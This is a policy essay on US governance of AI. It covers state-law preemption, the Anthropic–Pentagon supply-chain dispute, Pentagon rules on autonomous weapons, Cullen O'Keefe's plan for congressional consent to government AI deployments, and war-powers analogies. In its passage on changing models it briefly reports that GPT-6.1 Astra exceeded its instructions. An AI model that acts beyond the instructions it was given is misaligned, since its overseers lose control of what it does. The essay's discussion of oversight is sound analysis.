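The sponsors had already narrowed the override during seven weeks of talks with interested groups. The override in the June draft would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but sets no end date. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to even a three-year override, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

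The industry argues for one national rule because conflicting requirements cost money and hurt small companies most. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI, on its own assumptions. The estimate covers AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three disclosure laws that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

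A federal floor would leave states free to act when Congress does not. It would not give companies a single rule, and a strict state could still impose a longer wait than Congress intended. The case for overriding state law would be stronger if Congress required approval before release, since 50 separate review periods could delay a release far longer than one. With incident reports, by contrast, a company can meet every state's deadline by following the shortest one everywhere.

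### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The existing bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

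A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get that support (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks that will be hard unless Congress weakens the bill until it is of little use.

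He thinks narrower measures are more likely to pass, such as whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and perhaps kill switches. Members could also attach provisions to a bill that the president would find hard to veto. A clause restricting the president's own power over AI models would be a likely reason for a veto, so the part of the FRONTIER Act that would do most to prevent another Fable 5 order may be among the hardest to pass.

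Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills. It would have no power to stop a model, but it also wants to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts to find out what happened and advise Congress.

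## AI used by the government itself: the case for consent by Congress

Most AI bills before Congress concern models that companies sell to the public, not the government's own use of AI. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Cullen O'Keefe proposes that Congress set such limits itself, one deployment at a time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

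The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition by Anthropic summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

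In March 2026, after the talks collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label let the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, granted the company a preliminary injunction, and the final rulings in the two cases conflict.

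| | Designation under the defence procurement statute | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic could stop Claude from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary |

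Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only one of the cases to keep its ban. Other federal agencies may still use Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was already moving its classified work to other companies' models and expected to finish by October.

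The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

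Every AI developer trains its own models and can update them, so this reasoning could apply to any supplier that keeps a restriction the Pentagon dislikes. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the statute was written for. A hidden restriction could surprise a commander in battle, but the Pentagon knew about these restrictions and could have bought a different product without blacklisting the company.

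Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits?

The courts were deciding whether Hegseth had punished Anthropic lawfully, which leaves open whether a vendor, the executive or Congress should decide what the government may do with AI.

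A vendor has a good claim to judge whether its product works. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, notes that Anthropic apparently refused to support autonomous weapons because it thought its models were not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions. Anthropic's claim to decide how much surveillance Americans should live under is weaker, because nobody elected it. A vendor's limits also stop applying if the government switches to another vendor that doesn't impose them.

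The Pentagon reasonably worries that a supplier could interfere with a system that soldiers depend on. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His list is broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition. President Trump had already addressed the worry in June in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum requires contracts to stop vendors from disabling or degrading essential systems without federal approval.

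An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as far as the law does, and much of the relevant law is older than the technology. For example, an agency may lawfully buy data about people's movements. This caused little concern when an analyst needed a week to study one person, but a model could study everyone. Raul, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that Congress should settle such major questions, and that neither the White House nor rich technology companies should do so alone.

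### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

The executive branch has written its own rules for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

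The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and needs no senior review. Some supervised autonomous systems are also exempt from this review, such as those that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack. A crew under attack has no time to consult anyone, so the Pentagon gives permission in advance for a narrow, defensive purpose.

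The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it doesn't define. It doesn't require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people assume it does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that American diplomats described this vagueness as deliberate in 2016, because the right level depends on the situation. It also describes drones that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, though their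 operators must still approve each attack. The military could drop the approval requirement for weapons like these by changing a policy, without building anything new.

According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

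The directive gives Congress no part in approving a weapon, although separate laws require the Pentagon to report to Congress about autonomous weapons. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as software that searches Americans' records, so it covers only one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

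### Treating delay as a risk

In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

Delay can lead to soldiers' deaths, but whether it is worse than deploying a faulty system depends on the system. If a program for ordering spare parts makes mistakes, the army wastes money, and a month's delay might well be worse. But a weapon that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier kills children, which is far worse than a month of extra testing. A general instruction to prefer speed doesn't help officials tell these cases apart.

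A later memorandum built the same attitude into the procedure for approving weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If they do not act within 30 days, the requesting unit notifies Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days.

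This is a sensible way to handle an official's silence, because the weapon neither goes into use automatically nor waits indefinitely for a decision. The services also need not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed, which avoids delay without losing any learning. However, officials must justify every refusal in writing, while the Pentagon's announcement mentions no similar duty for approvals, so a busy official who is unsure will find it easier to approve.

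### O'Keefe's proposal

O'Keefe would let Congress refuse before the executive branch starts using a system. His scheme has seven steps.

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the government functions in which AI could most easily threaten the constitutional order. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. It bans the use of AI for those functions unless a statute expressly allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act already restricts the use of soldiers for domestic law enforcement in this way.
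3. It exempts systems that are unlikely to cause such harm, perhaps including "narrow" AI built for one task. It also exempts testing and development, since an agency needs to build a system before it can describe one.
4. An agency develops a prototype with generous funding from Congress.
5. The president submits a detailed proposal. It covers the system and its safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, how Congress can oversee it, and which later changes the agency may make.
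6. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill that allows only this deployment. The ban remains in force for everything else.
7. Federal employees who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do vendors who wilfully help them.

His list, which he doesn't claim is complete, leaves out weapons used abroad. Under it, Congress would vote on mass surveillance by AI but not necessarily on the autonomous weapons at issue in Anthropic's dispute.

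Under the seventh step, a company that refused to help with an unapproved surveillance system would be obeying a statute instead of enforcing its own policy, so the Pentagon would find it harder to call the refusal a supply chain risk. The threat of prosecution may have less effect on officials. O'Keefe models it on the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money that Congress has not provided, but nobody is known to have been prosecuted under that law. The Justice Department would also have to bring the cases, and the president could pardon the defendants.

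### Why obedient systems need more oversight

O'Keefe is most concerned about losing officials who can refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law, lack many of the president's legal protections, and may worry about their consciences or their next jobs. An obedient AI system would have none of these reasons to refuse.

In 1972 the Nixon White House gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. But officials do not always refuse. FBI agents secretly harassed civil rights leaders and anti-war groups for years, and the programme ended only after burglars stole the files and gave them to newspapers. Replacing officials with software would therefore remove a check on abuse that is unreliable but sometimes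 works.

The Senate votes on the people who run departments but not on everyone below them, because it doesn't have time and because one corrupt subordinate can do only limited damage. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

He has also proposed building government AI systems to obey the law, but he doesn't think that would be enough, because a clever system could find a legal way to do harm. Congress can't write a rule for every such case in advance. It could more easily question one finished system, much as senators question a nominee about past conduct.

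The White House wants military AI to be steerable and controllable, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11. That goal is reasonable, but a perfectly controllable system would also obey a commander who was breaking the law, so better engineering alone won't solve O'Keefe's problem.

### An AI system that chooses whom to investigate

O'Keefe imagines a system that searches for possible crimes by combining information the government already holds or can buy, such as mortgage applications and security-camera footage. It would also obtain warrants and recommend people for prosecution. He expects it would find thousands of crimes nobody had noticed.

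Suppose a government AI system finds 20,000 mortgage applications that seem to contain a lie, and prosecutors have time for 500 cases. A quarter of the applicants, 5,000 people, have donated to the opposition party. If politics played no part in the selection, about 125 of the 500 defendants would be donors. A malicious official could choose only donors, and every one of them might be guilty. Each defendant would struggle to prove selective prosecution, because the evidence of bias is in the 19,500 cases that prosecutors did not bring.

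Every step could count as a lawful use, so a contract limited to "all lawful uses" would not stop it. Under O'Keefe's plan, the agency would first have to ask Congress. Congressional staff could give the system pairs of files that were identical except for a political donation and see whether it ranked them differently. That would catch direct bias but not an official who reordered the list afterwards. Congress could also require a permanent record of all 20,000 rankings and a yearly comparison with the 500 prosecutions. If 200 defendants were donors, when about 125 would be expected, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

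Congress could allow only career investigators to use the system, bar the agency from adding tax records, and end the permission after two years. Members could set these conditions without understanding how the model works internally.

Agencies could abuse the exemption for testing. An agency learns most by trying the system on real files, where it will find real suspects. If investigators may act on what they find, the agency can use the system for years and call it a test. O'Keefe recognises this risk and thinks careful drafting can prevent it. One solution would be to allow tests only on closed cases.

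### Gridlock

The most obvious objection is that Congress barely manages its existing work. O'Keefe calls the concern reasonable but thinks automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous. He also points out that early Congresses set exact troop numbers and daily rations, and that members still involve themselves in major defence purchases.

Those precedents help him less than they seem to, because Congress has to pass spending bills or the government shuts down, while nothing would force it to vote on a fraud detector. If members handled all such requests in the yearly defence bill, a request that arrived at a random time would wait six months on average. If the length of the tasks that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it would nearly triple during that wait.

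Withdrawing permission would also take more votes than refusing it. Opponents in the Senate could block a deployment with 41 votes by filibustering it. Once Congress had approved a system, the president could veto any bill to withdraw permission, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to stop something it had allowed by a much smaller margin. A president who resists Congress's votes to end a war has the same advantage. O'Keefe mentions expiry dates as an option for particularly risky cases, but they would do more good as a standard condition, because the president would then need Congress's consent again to continue.

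A guaranteed vote within, say, 60 days would address much of the worry about delay, because Congress could still reject a request but could no longer block it by ignoring it. O'Keefe's plan doesn't include such a deadline.

### Expertise and changing models

Members of Congress would also need people who could tell a good test from a bad one. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan staff. It would examine classified systems in secure facilities and let members try prototypes. He doesn't want Congress to depend on the executive branch's testers, because they work for the branch asking for permission.

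The new office would compete for staff with AI companies, just as the government's testing centre does. It would also rely heavily on other people's tests, as O'Keefe accepts, so an agency could still mislead it by leaving out bad results. The minority staff would help, since they would have a motive to look for missing results even when the president's party controlled Congress. O'Keefe admits that more resources are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber".

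The fast turnover of models is a harder problem. O'Keefe suggests that each approval should allow some changes, such as security repairs and a better interface, and forbid others, such as new and riskier uses. But agencies will often want to replace the underlying model, which does not fit clearly into either category. OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra for respecting its instructions, then found a few weeks later that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded them. If the statute named one model, the agency would soon be stuck with an old one, but if it allowed any successor, Congress would be approving systems that had not yet been built.

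Directive 3000.09 contains a better rule. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so much that the first approval no longer covers them. Congress could write a similar rule, require each replacement model to pass the same tests as the original, and have its own research office check the results. Members would vote again only if the system's purpose or powers changed. There would be less democratic control over each version, but Congress can't realistically vote every few months on every model an agency uses.

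### Autonomous forces and the control of war

O'Keefe's plan fits domestic uses best, since police can usually wait for a new tool. With military systems, however, Congress may lose influence over a war without anyone breaking a rule.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, calls this kind of problem a "double black box" in her 2025 book of the same name. Secrecy already prevents most people from seeing how the government makes national security decisions. AI adds a system whose reasoning even its users may not understand. A congressional committee could therefore obtain every document about a strike and still not learn why the software recommended the target.

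In a 2023 essay for Lawfare, Deeks considered regulating high-risk national security AI in the same way as covert action, which the president must approve personally and report to Congress's intelligence committees. This would be faster than a vote and keep secrets better, but it would be weaker than O'Keefe's plan because the committees could object to a deployment but not block it. That may be the most Congress can get for a weapon the military needs within weeks.

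Autonomous forces could also weaken a president's political reasons for asking Congress. Two administrations have already avoided the War Powers Resolution's time limit partly by arguing that American forces faced little danger. A president who sent only machines could make that argument about almost any war. Such a president would also have less reason to fear voters' anger over dead soldiers, and less need for soldiers willing to fight. Still, the Iran war was unpopular even though relatively few Americans had died, so using machines would not remove every political risk.

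Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, complaining that war was changing "faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command without a vote and tell Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Pentagon aims to have a path to the command by October 2027. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners already had deadlines. Congress could use the request for budget powers to demand a say over which weapons the command may use without a human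 choosing the targets.

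## How far the war-powers argument carries over to AI releases

When a military sends out machines that choose their own targets, deploying AI and using force are the same decision, so the old arguments about who should control war apply directly. Most deployments are much less like a war. A company that sells a coding assistant has no enemy, and its customers can cancel. Both sides in the debate over AI releases still borrow reasons from the debate over war, and those reasons apply better to some deployments than to others.

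### Five reasons from war, applied to AI

The table rates each reason in three cases: a commercial release, an emergency order to stop a model already in use, and the government's own use of AI. Speed and secrecy usually favour leaving the decision to the executive, and the other three reasons favour giving it to a legislature.

| Reason | Commercial release | Emergency stop | Government use |
|---|---|---|---|
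| Events won't wait | Weak | Strong for the first few days | Depends on the system |
| Debate would reveal secrets | Weak, except for unrepaired flaws | Moderate | Strong for weapons and intelligence |
| Nobody can undo the decision | Strong for published weights | Weak | Strong |
| People at risk should consent | Supports a general law | Weak | Strong |
| Executives gradually take more power | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

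Alexander Hamilton's case for a single decision-maker in Federalist 70 suits a sudden attack better than an AI launch, because a company picks its own launch date. A rival may take some of the company's customers while it waits, but that loss builds up over weeks, and whoever writes the rules can plan for it. The closest AI equivalent to repelling an attack is an emergency stop. If criminals are already using a model against hospitals, one official must be able to act that day, but that need ends once the model is off. The government's hurry on 12 June 2026 might explain why it switched off Fable 5 within about a day, but not why it could keep the model off for 18 days without publishing its reasons.

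A company can't sell a model in secret, but it may need to hide a flaw that testers have found and nobody has fixed, because attackers could use the details. This justifies keeping test results confidential for a while, though not from the developer, which has to fix the flaw. Weapons and intelligence systems need more secrecy, though members of Congress can examine them in closed session.

Irreversibility was always a reason for caution about war, and for commercial AI it matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Yet the American review leaves out open-weight models for now, and China's approval rules may not cover publishing weights either. An emergency stop is easier to reverse than a release, because the government can restore access to the model, and far easier to put right than a wrongful conviction or a mistaken airstrike. It therefore needs an expiry date more than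 a vote beforehand.

A dangerous AI model, like a war, a car or a pesticide, can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Congress handles cars and pesticides by setting standards or letting agencies set them, so the consent argument supports a law about AI releases rather than a vote on each one. Congress also can't consent for the many people abroad whom a model might harm. The argument is much stronger when the government uses AI to decide whom to investigate or attack, because those people can't switch to another supplier.

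Presidents have gradually enlarged their war powers, and Congress has failed to stop them. AI company executives have drifted in a similar way, loosening their own safety policies as competition has grown. Officials can drift too, as they did when they announced a voluntary review and within weeks asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6.

### What changes when a private company decides

The country is supposed to stay at peace unless Congress votes for war, but anyone may sell a product without such a vote. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states, but it doesn't require anyone to ask Congress before trading. People who want a vote on AI releases therefore have to persuade Congress to require one, whereas critics of the Iran war can claim that the Constitution already requires a vote on war.

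The clause on declaring war covers private firms in one way, by letting Congress grant letters of marque, which once allowed private shipowners to attack enemy vessels. A company that the government hires to break into foreign criminals' computers is a fairly close modern equivalent. Releasing a general-purpose model is not closely comparable, since most of the developer's customers will use it for peaceful work.

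Releases are also far more frequent than wars. OpenAI alone released four major models between late June and mid-November 2026. If five developers each released four major models a year and the Senate debated each model for ten hours, the debates would take 25 eight-hour days a year. Senators would probably stop paying attention well before the twentieth debate.

### What the president can do without Congress

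In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion sorted presidential actions into three categories, and later courts have relied on it heavily.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An AI example |
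|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest | The commerce secretary suspends a model under the FRONTIER Act, if that bill becomes law |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain | The president orders a developer to delay a model and cites no statute |
| Forbidden it, expressly or by implication | At its lowest | The president ignores the FRONTIER Act's procedure, which would be the only one allowed |

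Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by asking companies to take part instead of ordering them to. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order sets no consequences for companies that decline, which could leave agencies room to create incentives. The Fable 5 letter, by contrast, was mandatory, and the government would argue that Congress authorised it through the export-control statutes. If using a model over the internet isn't an export, that argument fails and the letter becomes much harder to defend.

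Jackson's categories make Congress's words decisive, so it matters how clear those words must be. The Supreme Court came close to settling this in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs, because when Congress means to grant the power to tax, it does so expressly.

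The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues applied it, and found it telling that no president had used the act for tariffs in almost half a century. They also wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) notes that only the parts of the opinion with majority support are binding.

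Lower courts may still follow the other parts. Roberts suggested that judges should be sceptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to take over Congress's powers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* argues that no justice treated foreign affairs as an independent source of presidential power. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the case to affect executive power well beyond trade but thinks the future of the major questions doctrine is far from settled.

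The ruling helps AI developers less than it might seem to, because the 1977 act lets a president "prohibit" some exports. A ban on foreign access to a model would therefore fit the act's wording better than a tariff did. An order requiring every developer to get a licence before selling to Americans would have a much weaker legal basis. It would use an old statute for a new purpose, at enormous economic cost, and Congress has considered granting such powers but has not done so.

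Winning in court can also take too long to help. The tariffs stayed in force throughout the lawsuits, and the Supreme Court ruled 384 days after Trump announced the first tariffs. The Fable 5 suspension, by comparison, lasted 18 days.

### What Congress can and can't keep for itself

In the 1970s Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, persuaded an immigration judge to let him stay. A federal statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House voted to have him deported. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House was in effect making law, which requires both chambers to pass the same measure and send it to the president. Giroti (2026) writes in *Made in the U.S.A* that Congress had put similar vetoes into more than 200 statutory provisions.

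Congress therefore can't pass a law that lets the House, a committee or even both chambers block an AI model without involving the president. But it can ban a class of deployments and pass a new statute for each exception, as Cullen O'Keefe proposes for government use. *Chadha* also allows Congress to let a regulator object to a release, because a regulator carries out a law instead of making one.

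If Congress delegates the decision, it has to provide some guidance. Courts require only an "intelligible principle", and they have rarely found one missing. The FRONTIER Act would easily meet this test, since it sets a numerical threshold of harm for emergency orders. A law that let the president stop any model he thought unwise would be more doubtful. Several justices have wanted a stricter test, but the Supreme Court kept the lenient one in June 2025 when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service.

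*Delegating War Powers*, a law review article, finds little historical support for either the view that the power to start a war is too important for Congress to delegate or the view that foreign affairs call for unusually wide delegation. Early Congresses delegated the power to start wars rarely and narrowly, and broad delegation became accepted practice only during the Cold War. Yet every major American war in the six decades before the article appeared, from Vietnam to Iraq, relied on broad delegation. The article concludes that how Congress authorises force matters as much as whether it does. A permanent power over AI models could grow as the September 2001 authorisation of force did.

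### Would a release rule violate free speech?

Unlike an army, a company has a right to free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because it treated encryption as a weapon. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code can be speech and that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and denied applicants proper access to a judge. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* never became binding precedent.

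Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code deserves protection as speech. A year later, a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government could regulate what code does even though code also expresses ideas. Model weights are further from speech than source code is, since they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn ideas. A model's answers look more like speech, and users could claim a right to receive them. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

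If Congress required a licence to publish the weights of a frontier model, and judges treated publication as speech, they would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It requires a short, fixed period for review, after which the censor must allow the film or go to court and prove that it is unprotected. China's approval process, which has no deadline in the 2023 measures, would surely fail that test. Anthropic's draft bill has a better chance, because the government would have to convince a judge before halting a model. What happens when the government does not respond may therefore determine whether a release rule is constitutional, as well as how long companies wait.

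This objection doesn't apply to the government's own deployments, because a federal agency has no First Amendment right to use a model that Congress has forbidden it to use.

### Notice and wait: arms sales

A notice-and-wait rule falls between letting companies release models freely and making them get permission. Arms sales are the best American test of such a rule because the sales are commercial, the products come from private firms, and Congress has had decades of opportunities to object to individual deals.

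The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) describes how Congress reviews major arms sales. The State Department informally tells the two foreign affairs committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice. After formal notice, the sale must wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO and five close partners. The rule generally covers major equipment worth at least $14 million and other arms or services worth at least $50 million, with higher thresholds for those allies. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the wait. To block the sale, both chambers must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. According to Libnanews' *Weapons in Israel*, the 15-day and 30-day periods still applied in 2026.

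Before *Chadha*, Congress could block an arms sale without the president's signature, but it never did. The Congressional Research Service counts 298 resolutions against arms sales between 1974 and December 2024. One became law and delayed a sale to Jordan, but none blocked a sale. The table shows that result alongside four other disputes.

| Year | Proposed sale | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
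| 1981 | Radar planes and missiles for Saudi Arabia | The House objected, 301–111, but the Senate did not, 48–52 | The sale survived after President Reagan made written commitments |
| 1985 | Arms for Jordan | Passed a law against an immediate sale | Reagan postponed the sale until at least early 1986 |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Both chambers objected, but the Senate fell one vote short of overriding a veto | Reagan removed the Stinger missiles and sold the rest |
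| 2019 | 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan | Both chambers passed three resolutions | Trump vetoed them, and an override failed |
| 2026 | Bulldozers and bombs for Israel | The Senate refused to take up the resolutions, 40–59 and 36–63 | Congress did not block the sales |

The count of 298 makes Congress look slightly weaker than it is. Senators introduced about 60 of the resolutions on a single day in September 1976, and members often introduce one only to make a point. Congress has also changed deals without winning a final vote, as it did with the Stingers. When a member places a hold on a sale during the informal stage, the State Department generally delays formal notice, though no law requires it to.

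An emergency exception has weakened the rule further, because it removes the notice period if the president declares that a sale can't wait. Giroti counts three uses of the exception before 2019, but presidents used it at least once every year from 2022 to 2026. In 2026 the administration bypassed the normal review early in the war with Iran, according to Newsmax's *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026).

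Officials can also avoid giving notice by keeping transfers below the thresholds. Giroti cites a government audit that found 4,221 smaller transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, worth more than $11 billion, between January 2017 and 2020. AI developers could do the same by releasing many updates, each too small to require notice.

A similar rule for AI might work slightly better in one respect. Presidents veto resolutions to block arms sales because the sales are their own administration's deals. A president has no such stake in a company's new model and might sign a bill to block it. But a president would have that stake in the government's own AI systems, so Congress could expect about as much success in blocking those as it has had with arms sales.

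The record suggests that a regulator should have the power to object to a commercial release. A regulator could object without a president's signature, and its staff could test the model before the deadline for objecting. Congress could receive the same notice, so that members could ask questions early, the stage at which arms sales have been easiest to change.

### A stricter rule for nuclear agreements

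American companies can't export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until the two governments have a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The president submits the agreement to Congress for 30 days of consultation and then 60 days of review. If it meets the law's conditions for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, it takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. If it needs an exemption from any of those conditions, it can't take effect until Congress passes a resolution approving it.

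By the end of 2024, Congress had not blocked any of these agreements outright. It attached conditions to the agreement with China in 1985, and American companies could not make major nuclear exports there until President Clinton certified in 1998 that China had met them. President George W. Bush withdrew an agreement with Russia in 2008 after Russia invaded Georgia. India's agreement needed congressional approval because India accepted inspections at only some of its nuclear sites. Congress approved it in 2008 within a month of receiving it, after years of negotiation.

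The 90 days count only while Congress is in session, so the actual wait can be much longer. That would be a poor way to time an AI release, because an election could delay it by months. The two defaults would be more useful. A model that met published safety conditions could go on sale when the review window closed, while one that failed them would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. Officials would spend most of their time on the models that failed, and a developer could find out early whether its model met the conditions.

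### General limits or a vote on each case

Those who want Congress to set limits and leave individual decisions to others can point to the 298 resolutions. A power that Congress almost never manages to use can reassure the public without protecting it. Congress can write a rule before anyone knows which company will break it, so members have less chance to favour a firm in their state or punish one that criticised them. Judges can enforce a rule against a president or a company, but they are much less able to rule on whether a single vote was wise. A regulator can also apply the rule to twenty models a year and change the tests as the technology changes.

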